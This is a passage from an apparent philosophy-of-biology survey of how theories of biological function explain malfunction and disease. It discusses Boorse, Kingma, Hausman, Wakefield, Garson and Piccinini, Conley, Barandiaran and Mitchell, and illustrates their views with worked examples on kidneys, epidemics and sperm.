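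Kingma expects Boorse to reply that age and sex are the divisions that the concept of health uses, and that other divisions would define other concepts. He had already answered a similar objection about goals by saying that the choice of wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but does not make "wood" an evaluative concept. She accepts the reply but thinks it leaves Boorse with a more modest theory, which is free of values once the reference classes are chosen, though values may influence that choice.

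She shows that several obvious facts do not single out Boorse's reference classes. She does not show that values must do so, since biologists also choose classifications for what they help explain. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) likewise denies that personal or cultural values are needed to distinguish health from pathology, and argues that the charge of circularity rests on excessive methodological demands.

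A defender of Boorse could, for example, base the classes on the life cycle, since a species needs infants, adults and usually two sexes to continue, but not heavy drinkers. Queen bees would then count as a class despite their rarity. But a species could also continue if nobody lived past 70, so the proposal gives no reason to judge a woman of 72 by the standards of her own age group. Boorse's classes may be the ones physiologists find useful, with no single fact that justifies them all.

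The problem affects functions as well as diseases, because Boorse defines a part's normal function by what is typical in a class. Among people blind from birth, eyes do not typically contribute to survival by seeing, so relative to this class seeing is not a function of their eyes, and their eyes are no more defective than the cave fish's cyst. To say that the blind person's eye has failed and the fish's cyst has not, Boorse must be entitled to compare the person with sighted people and the fish only with its own species. Selected-effects theorists can group eyes by ancestry instead, but they then have to decide how recent the relevant selection must be.

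### How far below typical is too far?

The woman of 35 counts as abnormal because the cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean. With a cut-off of two and a half, the threshold would be 75 and her kidneys would count as normal. The distribution gives no reason to prefer either cut-off. Boorse says that the distance below the mean "can only be conventionally chosen", and in 1987 he called the line arbitrary. He added that most diseases involve deficits by any reasonable standard.

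This reply is adequate for borderline cases. No fact determines exactly how tall a person must be to count as tall, but few people would conclude that height is a matter of values. A woman with a filtration rate of 10 is ill under any reasonable cutoff.

In *Defining dysfunction*, Schwartz (2007) raised a harder problem, which Hausman summarises. A condition's frequency often seems to have little to do with whether it is pathological. Hay fever is pathological but affects a large minority of people, and hip dysplasia, a malformation of the hip joint, is common in some breeds of dog. Other conditions are very rare and involve somewhat worse functioning than usual, but are not pathological. Schwartz concludes that the line between normal and pathological functioning is neither arbitrary nor set by frequency, and that drawing it seems to require evaluating how the reduced functioning affects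 the organism.

The kidney example shows why common diseases are a problem. Suppose an inherited disease affects a tenth of the women in a class, and only the lowest 2.3 per cent of rates count as abnormal. Then fewer than a quarter of the affected women can count as having abnormal kidneys. A drug that improved everyone's kidneys would not reduce the number that count as abnormal, because there would still be a lowest 2.3 per cent.

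### Hausman on functional efficiency

Hausman agrees with Schwartz that frequency does not separate health from disease, but thinks Boorse never needed to say that it does. On Hausman's reading, statistics only identify the median level of functioning in the class, which serves as the standard of adequacy. A part is pathological if it works appreciably worse than the median, however many others do too. If a tenth of the class have failing kidneys, the median hardly changes, so all of those kidneys can count as pathological.

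This requires a measure of "worse" that does not depend on counting cases. Hausman compares two sets of capacities, C and C′, that a part might have within a system S with a goal G. C is functionally more efficient than C′ if and only if S is more likely to achieve G with C than with C′. The comparison applies to a particular reference class and a relevant environment, and assumes that the other parts are working adequately.

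Hausman argues that biologists have to make such comparisons before they can use statistics. Either too much or too little thyroid hormone can cause goitre and muscle weakness. If Jack's thyroid is overactive and Jill's is underactive, a survey of hormone levels cannot show whose thyroid works better. A physiologist has to find out how each level affects the body's goals before anyone can plot how efficient thyroids usually are.

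Adding an invented chance of survival to the kidney example separates efficiency from rarity:

| Filtration rate, women aged 30–39 | Share of class with a lower rate | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 50% | 0.990 |
| 87 | 7% | 0.990 |
| 76 | 0.8% | 0.989 |
| 45 | under 0.1% | 0.940 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.300 |

A rate of 76 is rare in this class, but it reduces the chance of survival by only 0.001. If the goal is survival, Hausman can say that the woman's kidneys are healthy, though slightly less efficient than the median. The rates of 45 and 10 are both so rare that their positions in the distribution hardly distinguish them, although a rate of 10 is far more dangerous.

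Hausman's definition also has a circularity problem. It assumes that the other parts work adequately, and he explains adequacy by comparing efficiencies. Plantinga made a similar complaint about the propensity theory. Hausman replies that pathologists start by assuming that statistically normal functioning is adequate, and revise this assumption as they learn more. This is reasonable as a method of inquiry, but it gives statistics a larger role than his definition suggests.

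Hausman also departs from Boorse by allowing exceptions to the median. Teeth without decay set the standard for healthy teeth even where most people have some decay, because perfect teeth are readily attainable. Severe fever or paralysis is pathological no matter how many people have it, unless better functioning is extremely rare.

Even with these exceptions, someone must still decide in many cases how far below the median a part must function to count as malfunctioning. Hausman thinks little of theoretical importance depends on the answer. Suppose George can walk only two blocks before his hip hurts unbearably, while Peter can walk for miles but not jog. Peter's hip is healthier, and a physiologist can establish this without deciding whether either hip is diseased. On this view malfunction is usually a matter of degree. This is less of a loss than it may seem, because a stopped heart still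 counts as malfunctioning by any standard.

Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, tries to keep a definite threshold. He proposes that a part works normally if it produces the effect the rest of the body needs from it, and malfunctions if it does not. The heart of a resting adult has to pump about five litres of blood a minute to keep other organs working, so the needs of those organs set the heart's threshold. Statistics can provide evidence of the threshold but do not determine it. By this standard, the woman of 35 has normal kidneys if they clear her blood well enough for her other organs to do their work.

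Schramme admits that this does not remove the problem, because the other organs can also work better or worse. The heart's threshold depends on whether the body is resting or running, and he leaves the choice between these states to the researcher's interests. His proposal is most useful where a small drop in one part's performance makes another part stop working. Where performance declines gradually throughout the body, the proposal moves the question of how much is enough from one part to the next.

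### Boorse against Wakefield

Jerome Wakefield, a philosopher of psychiatry, agrees with Boorse that every medical disorder involves some part that fails to perform its biological function, and that such failure is a matter of fact. But Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, argues that the failure must also harm the person to count as a disorder, and that whether it does is a value judgment.

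Boorse and Wakefield disagree mainly about very small failures. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt objected that, on Boorse's theory, a single dead cell would make a person unhealthy. Boorse accepts this because he thinks everyone has some pathology and perfect health is an ideal nobody attains. Wakefield replies that Boorse confuses a diseased part with a diseased person, since a person can be completely healthy even if some part is not. He also cites people who carry an infection without becoming ill, and people with *situs inversus totalis*, whose internal organs mirror the usual layout. In his view, these people have malfunctioning parts but no disorder.

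In a 2014 reply to his critics, according to Schramme, Boorse insisted that functional efficiency is measurable and kept his answer about the dead cell. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, argues that doctors do not distinguish between a disease of a part and a disease of the person. Anyone whose prostate is inflamed has prostatitis, even if he never notices it. Boorse also quotes a pathology textbook that defines emphysema by damage to the lungs' airspaces. By the textbook's account, about half the population may have some emphysema, but only 1.8 per cent of people in an American survey had ever been diagnosed with it.

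Boorse counts ten counterexamples in Wakefield's article and rejects all of them. He says that some, such as *situs inversus*, involve no malfunctioning part, and that medicine classifies the rest, including the state of a kidney donor, as disorders. He also argues that the distinction between part and person would not support a harm condition even if doctors drew it, because a condition can involve the whole person without being harmful.

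Boorse has strong evidence about how pathologists use words, but Wakefield does not think pathologists have the final say about what "disorder" means. *A Domino Theory of Disease* offers another way to exclude the dead cell, without a value judgment about harm. It counts a malfunction as a disease only if the malfunction makes other traits fail too.

Who is right about the dead cell matters little for a theory of function, because Boorse could add a harm condition to his definition of disease without changing his definition of normal function. The more important disagreement is over what a function is, since Wakefield holds a selected-effects account. In *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, Cosmides and Tooby (1999), two evolutionary psychologists who find his view useful, argue that natural selection organised each mental mechanism to solve a particular problem under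 ancestral conditions, and that this supplies the criteria for whether the mechanism is working or malfunctioning.

In practice the two theories usually identify the same malfunctions, as Wakefield says, but they can differ when conditions have changed. Suppose that selection favoured a mechanism for storing fat because it helped people survive famines, and that food is now so plentiful that it typically no longer does. If the mechanism fails in one woman, Wakefield has to call this a malfunction, and he can deny that it is a disorder only because it does her no harm. Boorse can say that nothing has malfunctioned, and so that she has no disorder, because storing fat in this way no longer typically contributes to survival.

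Reading raises the opposite problem, because people have not been doing it long enough for selection to have built a part of the brain for it. Suppose reading now typically helps adults survive, and an unusual pattern of connections in one man's brain prevents him from learning to read. Boorse can count this as a malfunction. To agree, a selected-effects theorist has to find an older function that the man's brain also fails to perform, perhaps in processing speech or visual shapes. If every older function is intact, Wakefield must say that the man has no disorder, however much his inability to read harms him.

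## How parts can fail: rare performance, unusual situations and epidemics

Boorse can say that a damaged heart is malfunctioning because he compares it with other hearts. The propensity theory contains no such comparison, and a heart too damaged to pump does not improve its bearer's chances of survival.

The propensity theory handles failure well when the cause lies outside the part. The zoo-born polar bear's fur and the heart patient's lungs still have their dispositions and lack only the conditions they need. But a heart whose muscle has died would not pump in any habitat or in any body. If a heart has the function of pumping only while it has a disposition to pump, this one does not have that function and so cannot be failing to perform it.

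Cummins's account faces the same problem. A malfunctioning part has a function that it cannot perform, which is impossible if functions are present dispositions. Most diseased hearts still pump to some extent, but this helps only a little, because the function of a heart is presumably to pump *enough* blood, and a failing heart can no longer do that. Cummins was willing to say that such a heart lacks this function, but most defenders of goal-contribution theories want to keep the concept of malfunction because medicine relies on it.

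### Judging a part by others of its type

The standard solution is to assign functions to types of trait and judge each individual trait by its type. A dead heart has the function of pumping because hearts in general help animals survive by pumping, and it malfunctions because it cannot pump. Boorse's theory works this way, as does the newer goal-contribution account. In *Function Drives Structural Development*, Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to organisms' goals within reference classes of a population.

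This repair works only if something other than the function of pumping makes the dead heart a heart. Otherwise the theory is circular, as Nanay complained. Ancestry is the obvious candidate. Selected-effects theorists need a similar rule, because some of their critics argue that selection favoured only hearts that could pump, so a heart defective from birth never belonged to the favoured type. These theorists can reply that such a heart belongs by descent, whatever it can do. A forward-looking theorist can give the same reply, but must then accept that history determines what a trait is, even if it does not determine what the trait is for.

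The repair also weakens the propensity theory's claim about explanation. Bigelow and Pargetter wanted an animal's functions to help explain how that animal fares, but the repair makes the dead heart's function a fact about other animals' hearts. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, repeats an objection of this kind to both biostatistical and selected-effects theories: neither a population's statistics nor its evolutionary history causally affects how an organism is working now. The objection matters less for malfunction than for successful functioning. The patient dies because her heart does not pump, which is a fact about her own heart. We need the heart's function only to identify pumping, among the countless things her heart does not do, as the one it ought to be doing.

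New traits are harder to accommodate. Forward-looking theorists say that a useful mutation has a function in the first animal that carries it. But Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, ask how a theory that requires regular contributions can give a function to the first trait of its type before that trait has made enough contributions. One possible answer is that a trait can contribute regularly within a single life, as a new kind of heart valve would with every beat. If the valve then tears, though, there are no others to compare it with, so only its past work distinguishes it from a flap that was never useful.

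### Kingma's dilemma

Anyone who compares a part with others of its type must also decide which situations to compare. A heart rate of 150 beats a minute may be healthy in a runner but alarming in someone asleep. In 2010 Kingma argued that no choice of situations lets statistical theories give the right results. Thorell sets out Kingma's dilemma, which can be broken into five steps.

1. On a statistical theory, a part is healthy if it works about as well as is typical, and diseased if it works much less well.
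2. "Typical" can mean typical across all situations, or typical of the situation the organism is in.
3. Suppose it means typical across all situations. The gut of someone who has not eaten since yesterday, or who is running hard, does much less than guts typically do. The theory then counts an organ that is rightly idle as diseased.
4. Suppose it means typical of the present situation. The idle gut now counts as healthy. But livers typically fail after a large overdose of paracetamol, so a liver that fails after an overdose counts as healthy too.
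5. So the theory gives the wrong result either for organs that are rightly idle or for organs that poison has damaged.

Step 4 applies to many medical conditions. Thorell points out that broken bones are a typical result of violence and scurvy is a typical result of going without vitamin C, and that many such conditions are paradigm cases of pathology.

Boorse has a partial answer to step 3, because he requires only that parts be ready to perform their functions on the occasions that typically call for them. An empty gut is ready to digest the next meal. But a runner who has just eaten digests her food slowly, because her muscles are taking the blood. Boorse could say that running is not an occasion that calls for digestion, but he would then have to explain why an overdose is an occasion that calls for a working liver.

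*Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* gives malaria as a counterexample to the view that what livers typically do after a paracetamol overdose need not set any standard, because human bodies did not evolve to cope with the drug. The malaria parasite was part of the environment in which human bodies evolved, so infection is a normal situation by this test, yet what the parasite typically does to people is a disease.

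Hausman suggested comparing a part's dispositions with those of the whole reference class, not only with those of organisms in the same situation. The poisoned liver has lost an ability that livers in its class typically have, whereas the empty gut can still digest. Kingma replied in 2016 that this gives the wrong result for sleep and for several processes involved in reproduction. A sleeping woman is much less able to notice danger than women of her age typically are, but she is not ill. Hausman could answer that she still has the ability, because she would notice danger if she woke. But he would then have to explain why the poisoned liver, which needs an antidote, has not kept its ability too.

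### Appropriate situations and appropriate rates

Garson and Piccinini answered Kingma in 2014 with a revised version of Boorse's theory. They had already circulated its main ideas in a 2011 draft, *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, which sets out the theory in four clauses.

1. A trait's functions are the contributions it typically makes to survival or reproduction, when it contributes to them.
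2. The appropriate situations for performing a function are the typical situations in which the trait makes that contribution.
3. An appropriate rate is one that contributes adequately to survival and reproduction in those situations.
4. A trait malfunctions if it is unable to perform its function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

The condition at the end of clause 1 limits the theory to occasions when a trait does some good, and the trait's function depends on what good it does then. In the published version, Garson and Piccinini replaced "typical" contributions with "non-negligible" ones. The change helps with traits that have several functions. If a bird uses its beak mostly to feed and preen and occasionally to fight off a rival, fighting may be a non-negligible contribution even though it isn't a typical one. They also replaced reproduction with inclusive fitness, which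 includes benefits to relatives.

Clause 2 is the main part of the reply to Kingma. Guts contribute to survival by digesting, and they typically do so when they contain food and the body is not working hard. When a woman runs after lunch, her gut is in a different situation. Its slow digestion is not a malfunction, provided it would digest at an adequate rate if she sat down. Dong and Piccinini describe the case as a tradeoff. The body does not have enough blood to supply both the muscles during hard exercise and the gut during digestion, so it sends the blood where the need is more urgent.

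The theory gives a different result for the poisoned liver. Livers help people survive by clearing wastes and drugs from the blood, and they typically do so in people who have not taken an overdose. What livers do after an overdose therefore sets no standard for livers, however typical it may be. Under clause 4, the poisoned liver is malfunctioning because many of its cells are dead and it could not work at an adequate rate in an ordinary situation. On this theory, step 4 of the dilemma rests on the false assumption that every situation has its own standard of normal function. Only situations in which a part typically does some good have one.

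This seems to be the right answer to the overdose, but it works because the damage outlasts the poison. Curare, a plant poison that hunters put on arrows, stops muscles from responding to nerves. It paralyses the muscles that draw air into the lungs, and they recover as the body clears the drug. Even while paralysed, these muscles would work well in an ordinary situation, one without curare. Under clause 4, then, they are not malfunctioning, and neither is the runner's gut.

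Garson and Piccinini could say that the drug has changed the muscles themselves, so that they temporarily cannot work in *any* situation. But exercise changes the gut too, by reducing its blood supply. The idea of a tradeoff distinguishes the cases better. The runner's gut slows down because her body is diverting blood to a more urgent use, which helps her. Paralysis of the breathing muscles helps the hunter but not the prey. On this proposal, a part that falls short is not malfunctioning if its reduced performance regularly contributes to the organism's goals. Sleep would pass the same test. The proposal goes beyond the four clauses, which mention only what the part contributes, not what its inactivity contributes.

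Clause 3 also does not specify what counts as an adequate contribution. It might be one that keeps the organism alive, or one that keeps it about as fit as others in its class, and choosing between these raises the dispute over cut-offs again.

### Sperm and the probability of success

A theory based on typical contributions should have trouble with traits that nearly always fail. Hundertmark and colleagues discuss Millikan's example of human sperm, of which at most one in 300 million fertilises an egg. Heart sounds often help doctors make a diagnosis. If functions are effects that regularly do some good, making sounds looks like a better candidate for a function for the heart than fertilising eggs does for sperm.

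The answer that Garson and Piccinini gave in 2014, which Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, quote in reply, uses conditional probability. Let F be the event that a sperm fertilises an egg, and C the event that it contributes to survival or inclusive fitness in any way at all. The unconditional probability is tiny:

P(F) ≤ 1/300,000,000, or about 0.000000003.

But clause 1 concerns what a trait does *when* it contributes, so the relevant figure is

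P(F | C) = P(F and C) / P(C).

Suppose that for every 99 sperm that contribute by fertilising an egg, one contributes in some other way. Then P(F | C) = 99/100 = 0.99. The number 300 million does not enter this calculation, so if sperm contributed a thousand times less often in both ways, the conditional probability would still be 0.99.

The same calculation applies to heart sounds. A heart contributes to survival with every beat, almost always by pumping, while its sounds help only when a doctor is listening, which is rare. The proportion of hearts whose sounds are ever useful may be larger than the proportion of sperm that fertilise an egg, but sounds account for a minute share of what hearts contribute to survival.

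Conditional probability can show which of a trait's effects matters most, but not that any of them is a function. Suppose a certain kind of birthmark has helped someone only once, when rescuers used it to identify a lost child. Given that a birthmark of this kind contributes at all, the probability that it does so by identifying a child is 1. But the identification was a lucky accident, like the headache in Dong and Piccinini's example that sends a man out to buy painkillers shortly before a bomb destroys his office. The theory therefore still needs a minimum level of regularity that sperm reach and the birthmark does not. Dong and Piccinini suggest that an effect is regular enough if natural selection could act on it.

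### When most parts of a type fail

Karen Neander pointed out in the 1980s that a disease could become so common that it would no longer count as one under the theory. Suppose that an infection blinds more and more people. At first the blind are a minority, and their eyes malfunction by comparison with everyone else's. As the infection spreads, fewer eyes contribute to survival by seeing. Eventually eyes no longer typically make this contribution, so under the theory seeing is no longer their function and blind eyes are not malfunctioning.

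Hundertmark and colleagues use pneumonia as their example, but blindness is a better test because people survive it. People whose lungs stop supplying oxygen soon die, so most of the living would still have working lungs.

Boorse anticipated this kind of problem in 1977, when he added a separate clause on universal diseases to his account of health as normal functioning. The clause works well for polluted air, because irritated lungs still supply oxygen, and the irritation can limit that function. It helps less with the epidemic of blindness, because if eyes no longer typically contribute by seeing, blindness does not limit any of their normal functions.

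Hundertmark and colleagues add a related problem, which they call pandemic futile functioning. Eyes may respond to light properly but do no good because another part of the body has failed or the surroundings have become too hostile. If this happened to most people, eyes would lose their function even though nothing was wrong with them. Bigelow and Pargetter could avoid this by taking a healthy body as the eye's natural habitat, but a goal-contribution theorist who counts actual contributions cannot.

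In their 2024 reply, Dong and Piccinini again use the conditional form of the theory, on which functions are the contributions that traits make when they do contribute. So to identify them, one should look at the traits that are working well.

| Stage of the epidemic | Share of people's eyes that can see | Share of helpful eyes that help by seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 98% | nearly 100% |
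| Near its peak | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Everyone is blind | 0% | no helpful eyes to count |

The reply succeeds as long as some eyes can see. The few sighted people show what eyes do when they help, and by that standard all the other eyes malfunction. In the last row, the calculation fails because it divides zero by zero. Dong and Piccinini cover this case by claiming that if the traits were to contribute, they would do so by performing the function in question. This claim is about what eyes would do if things were different, so it is no longer a statistic about what they do.

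They also say that functions persist as long as the underlying capacity exists, but this does not help with the hardest cases. Once the infection has destroyed an eye's retina, the eye no longer has the capacity to see, just as a heart whose muscle has died can no longer pump.

Hundertmark responded by asking whether, on this view, a type can have a function that none of its members performs. If so, an epidemic cannot remove a function, but types acquire functions too easily. A womb that released mature eggs would contribute to reproduction, and natural selection could favour it for doing so. Releasing eggs would then be a function of the womb, although ovaries do this and no womb ever has. Requiring some members of the type to perform the function avoids this result, but then an epidemic that affected every member would remove the function. Hundertmark adds that every ordinary trait would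 also start to malfunction as soon as one animal acquired an improved version.

The last point is the weakest, because Garson and Piccinini require an adequate rate, not the best rate anyone achieves. An ordinary heart does not become inadequate when a better one appears. The womb is a more serious problem, but more for Hundertmark's summary of the theory than for Dong and Piccinini's own wording. He takes them to mean that an activity is a function if performing it *would* help, but they wrote that a trait's function is what it would do if it contributed. If an idle womb contributed to reproduction, it would almost certainly do so by carrying a fetus, not by releasing eggs.

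But that reply requires a way to tell whether an idle womb would have to change less to carry a fetus or to release eggs. The anatomy makes the answer obvious here, but it is less obvious for the cave fish's cyst. If the cyst contributed to the fish's survival, it might do so by seeing, since it evolved from an eye, and then it would be malfunctioning and not merely vestigial. Nanay's theory had the same difficulty with the wings of the kiwi and the deformed sparrow.

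Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and teleology*, had already concluded that statistical theories fail for this reason. He reviewed several defenses of them and argued that a trait's function depends on how it *would* behave in the relevant situations, which statistics about typical behavior do not capture. The 2024 exchange supports him, since Dong and Piccinini had to go beyond the statistics to deal with an epidemic that affected everyone.

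Hundertmark and colleagues think the theory needs to take account of the past. On their view, eyes still have the function of seeing during the epidemic because they used to help people by seeing. This is plausible, but it proves less than their title claims, because it requires only past contributions, not past selection. A theorist could measure what eyes typically do over the last few centuries, rather than just this year, without asking whether eyes that could see had ever competed with eyes that could not. That would not be a selected-effects account. Hundertmark and colleagues also use selection to explain why one successful sperm in 300 million is enough. Selection requires reproduction, so it could favour sperm despite their low rate of success.

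They also propose a compromise, which they call "blueprint functions". A trait's blueprint function is what it would contribute to a system's capacities if the system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as fully functional and natural, but the trait itself need not have a history of selection. This closely resembles the propensity theory's treatment of organs. It also supplies the independent account of a healthy body that Plantinga found missing from that theory, but it relies on the history that Bigelow and Pargetter wanted to avoid.

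### Conley: the same capacity under harder conditions

Brandon Conley argued in 2023 that a broken part usually still has the relevant capacity in a weaker form, so it does not have to borrow its function from other parts. The contradiction that seemed to rule out malfunction arises because the phrase "capable of pumping" does not specify the conditions. A doctor may say, without contradicting herself, that a failing heart is incapable of pumping efficiently and that treatment could make it pump efficiently. The heart cannot pump efficiently under ordinary conditions, but it can if medicine, exercise or surgery restores the right ratio between its strength and the patient's blood pressure.

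Conley illustrates the point with two rockets that are identical except that one has an empty tank. An engineer preparing for the next day's launch can truly say that the empty rocket is capable of launching, since someone only has to fill the tank and press the button. If a villain runs towards the button, the engineer's supervisor can truly say that the same rocket is incapable of launching. The engineer treats the fuel as one of the things that would trigger the launch, while the supervisor treats it as something the rocket must already have to be capable of launching.

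Conley groups together all capacities that differ only in this way. Let T be the ordinary conditions in which healthy hearts pump efficiently, and let R be the condition that the ratio of strength to blood pressure is right. A healthy heart already meets R, so it pumps efficiently given T. A failing heart pumps efficiently given T *and* R. The two capacities have the same result, depend on the same conditions overall, and play the same part in explaining how blood carries oxygen round the body. If the failing heart needs medicine to pump well, the whole circulation depends on that medicine too. The failing heart therefore has the function of pumping efficiently, but it malfunctions because it needs more help than a normal heart to do so.

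This removes the contradiction and fits how doctors move between diagnosis and treatment. On Conley's view, as Dong and Piccinini describe it, a malfunctioning item fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems, and they welcome this as support for their own account. That comparison is one way of using Conley's view, but he deliberately leaves open how to choose the normal capacity against which a part is measured. The
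 standard could come from typical hearts, natural selection, a designer's intentions or nearby possible worlds. Conley explains how a part can have a function that it is now unable to perform, but not which standard makes it a failure.

Conley's model also needs limits on which conditions can be added. With enough repairs, including a new lens, a retina and a nerve, even the cave fish's cyst would be capable of seeing. Conley says that these limits must come from the theory of function that is combined with his model. A goal-contribution theorist can say that sight doesn't help these fish survive, so the cyst has no function that it could fail to perform. But this again judges the cyst by what is typical of the species. If an epidemic blinded a whole species, the same test would imply that none of their blind eyes were malfunctioning.

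### Barandiaran: what the rest of the body needs

Like other organisational theorists, Barandiaran looks for the standard inside the organism. On his view, the state of the rest of the body determines how much each part has to do. Blood must circulate at a certain pace and the body must replace its sugar at a certain rate, whatever happens in other bodies.

He developed his account in response to an earlier organisational one by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio. On their view, a part malfunctions when it meets the demands of the body's present state but cannot adjust when the body regulates itself into a different state. Their example is a coronary artery that carries enough blood while a person rests but cannot widen enough for the greater flow she needs when she runs from danger.

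Barandiaran objects that this definition leaves out obvious malfunctions. An artery that has stiffened so much that it slowly harms a resting person would not count, because no change of state is involved. Nor would a nervous system that fails to send the signal to change, since the definition applies only to the parts that receive it. He thinks Saborido and colleagues reached this view because they treat functioning as all or nothing, so that every part of a living body functions until the body dies. In his view, functioning comes in degrees, and most regulation is continuous adjustment, as when hormone levels rise and fall.

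His own account starts from the variables that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its temperature and oxygen level. In some states, the organism could stay alive indefinitely if undisturbed. In others, which he calls precarious, it is still alive but will die unless something changes. The *normative field* specifies, for each precarious state, the smallest constant change that would prevent death. A part functions properly when what it does is in line with that change.

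Suppose an animal burns 6 units of sugar an hour and dies when its store runs out. If its supply is constant, it needs at least 6 units an hour to stay alive.

| What the gut does | Effect on the sugar store | Barandiaran's description |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs 7 units an hour | Rises | Functions properly |
| Absorbs 2 units an hour | Falls, but more slowly | Subfunction |
| Absorbs nothing | Falls at the full rate | Nonfunction |
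| Leaks 1 unit an hour out of the body | Falls faster | Malfunction |

Barandiaran reserves "malfunction" for operations that are not in line with what the body needs, but most other writers would apply the word to all of the last three rows. His distinction is useful because a gut that absorbs too little and a gut that drains the body may call for different treatment.

On this account, an epidemic doesn't change whether a part is failing, since each part is judged by the needs of its own body. The account also seems to deal with both sides of Kingma's dilemma. A runner's body can go an hour without the sugar in her lunch but not without oxygen, so her gut is doing all that her body currently needs. After an overdose, the body needs the drug cleared from the blood, and a failing liver doesn't meet that need, even if no other liver would either.

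The drawback is that this standard is very low. A person can be blind or infertile throughout a long life, so if the field covers only what keeps an individual alive, neither condition need involve any failure of function. To count them as failures, Barandiaran would have to add other ends, such as reproduction, or a standard for living well.

When a patient's heart stops, her body still needs its blood pumped, but that need does not by itself make pumping the heart's job. Her spleen isn't pumping blood either, and nobody would say that it has failed. One could answer that her heart met this need until yesterday, which appeals to the past, though only to the past of one animal. That answer does not cover a baby whose heart has never worked and whom a machine has kept alive since birth. To say that the baby's heart has failed and the baby's spleen has not, one has to compare them with other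 people's hearts and spleens.

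## Whether present benefit explains why a trait exists, and which benefits count

Comparing the baby's heart with other people's hearts may show that the baby's heart has failed, but it does not explain why people have hearts. Selected-effects theorists expect a function claim to help explain that. Forward-looking theorists either try to explain it by present benefit or deny that a function claim has to.

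### Survival, spread and workings

In many primate species, males are larger than females and fight one another for mates. A biologist could ask why one large male fathered more young than a smaller rival, why males of the species are large, or how a male's body produces the strength to win a fight.

The large male's size explains his success if it made him likely to win, however he came to be large. To explain why males are large, a biologist has to show that large males in earlier generations left more sons than small ones, and that the sons took after their fathers. To explain how the large male's body works, a biologist can describe his muscles, heart and lungs without mentioning rivals or ancestors.

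Large males can have more sons than small males without large size becoming more common. Suppose that large males have three sons on average and small males have two, and that 10 per cent of males are large. If sons inherit their fathers' size, the share of large males in the next generation is (0.10 × 3) ÷ (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 2) = 0.14. If the advantage stays the same, more than 85 per cent of males are large after ten generations. But if a male's size depends only on what he ate as an infant, and the food supply does not change, the share stays at 10 per cent, even though large males have the same propensity to outbreed small ones as in the first case.

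| Account of function | Why did this male do well? | Why are males large? | How does his body work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects | Not directly, since the function concerns earlier males | Yes, in part | Not directly |
| Propensity theory | Yes | Only with further facts about inheritance and rivals | Partly, through its hierarchy of parts |
| Goal-contribution | Yes, if his size contributed to one of his goals | No | Yes, for whatever serves his goals |
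| Causal-role | Only if breeding is the capacity under analysis | No | Yes |

Boorse denies that a function has to explain why a trait is there. He takes a function claim to be about how a system achieves its goals. In his example, a soldier's pocketbook performs the function of protecting him when it stops a bullet, even though he was carrying it for some other reason.

Piccinini gives a medical example of this kind of explanation. After a skin graft, small blood vessels in the graft join the patient's own, and new vessels grow into it, following chemical signals and differences in pressure. The new connections can also raise blood pressure too much. Piccinini argues that only an account based on the organism's goals can treat restored circulation as the function and excess pressure as a fault. He admits that cells' ability to follow these signals is probably an ancient adaptation, but points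 out that it works just as well in grafts, for which it presumably did not evolve. A selected-effects theorist could answer that selection favoured the regrowth of vessels in damaged tissue, and that a graft is damaged tissue too. Still, the example shows that a surgeon can explain the healing without settling that question.

### Is the historical explanation circular?

Bigelow and Pargetter argue that the selected-effects account cannot even explain why a trait has persisted. On that account, "large size has the function of winning fights" means roughly that large size persisted because it won fights. Adding that it persisted *because* it has this function then amounts to saying only that it persisted because it persisted in that way. They conclude that a function can explain persistence without circularity only if it is a propensity.

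The sentence they attack is circular, but selected-effects theorists do not need it, because on their view the function claim already states the explanation. Sunburn is similar. By definition, sunburn is a burn that the sun caused, so it would be circular to say that the sun caused a burn because the burn was sunburn. But a doctor who calls a patient's red skin sunburn has still explained why it is red, and that explanation could be wrong.

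Claims about selected effects can also be tested and found wrong, so they are not empty explanations. Mitchell describes how biologists tested two explanations of large size in male primates. Darwin thought large size helped males win fights for mates. In 1972 Robert Selander suggested that a difference in size allowed the sexes to eat different foods. The difference should appear in monogamous species, in which a male and a female feed together, if Selander was right, and in polygamous species, in which the winner of a fight may gain a whole harem, if Darwin was right. Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey compared species in 1977 and found it in the polygamous ones.

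Bigelow and Pargetter have a better case about whether a trait will persist. Whether males will still be large in a thousand years depends partly on whether size keeps helping them, and past fights do not guarantee that it will.

### What Mitchell's criticism establishes

Mitchell objects that Bigelow and Pargetter do not address the problem historical theories were meant to solve, which is how a consequence of a trait can explain why the trait exists. Their theory explains why a large male reproduces more successfully than a small one, but not why males are large.

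She illustrates the gap with the Maring people of Papua New Guinea, who went through cycles of war and truce in which the victors sometimes took their enemies' land. In the 1970s the anthropologist Andrew Vayda used this benefit to help explain why the wars occurred. He later called that a fallacy, because a practice can be beneficial without existing for that reason. He looked for a mechanism connecting the benefit to the wars, and documented that land was short in the 1950s and that individuals consciously acted on the shortage.

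Bigelow and Pargetter could reply that propensities, together with inheritance and less successful rivals, explain the spread of a trait. Males are now large because large size gave earlier males a propensity to win fights, and their sons inherited their size. This is correct, but those propensities belonged to males that are now dead. A living male's propensity cannot explain why he and his neighbours are already large, so the improved explanation is historical.

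Bigelow and Pargetter are therefore right that selection works through propensities, and Mitchell is right that a present propensity does not explain why a trait exists. Neither point shows which of these facts should be called a "function". Mitchell accepts this, since she thinks scientists use the word in different projects and that arguing about which project matters most is fruitless.

Mitchell does think that history matters to some functions, and she offers a real counterpart to Bigelow and Pargetter's five-minute-old world. Monarch butterflies taste bad because their caterpillars store a substance from milkweed, and birds learn to avoid their bright colours. She takes the viceroy, an unrelated butterfly with nearly the same pattern, to be a palatable mimic. Both patterns keep birds away, but she says the monarch's has the function of warning them and the viceroy's has the function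 of deceiving them. She concludes that identical structures with the same present effects can differ in function because their histories differ.

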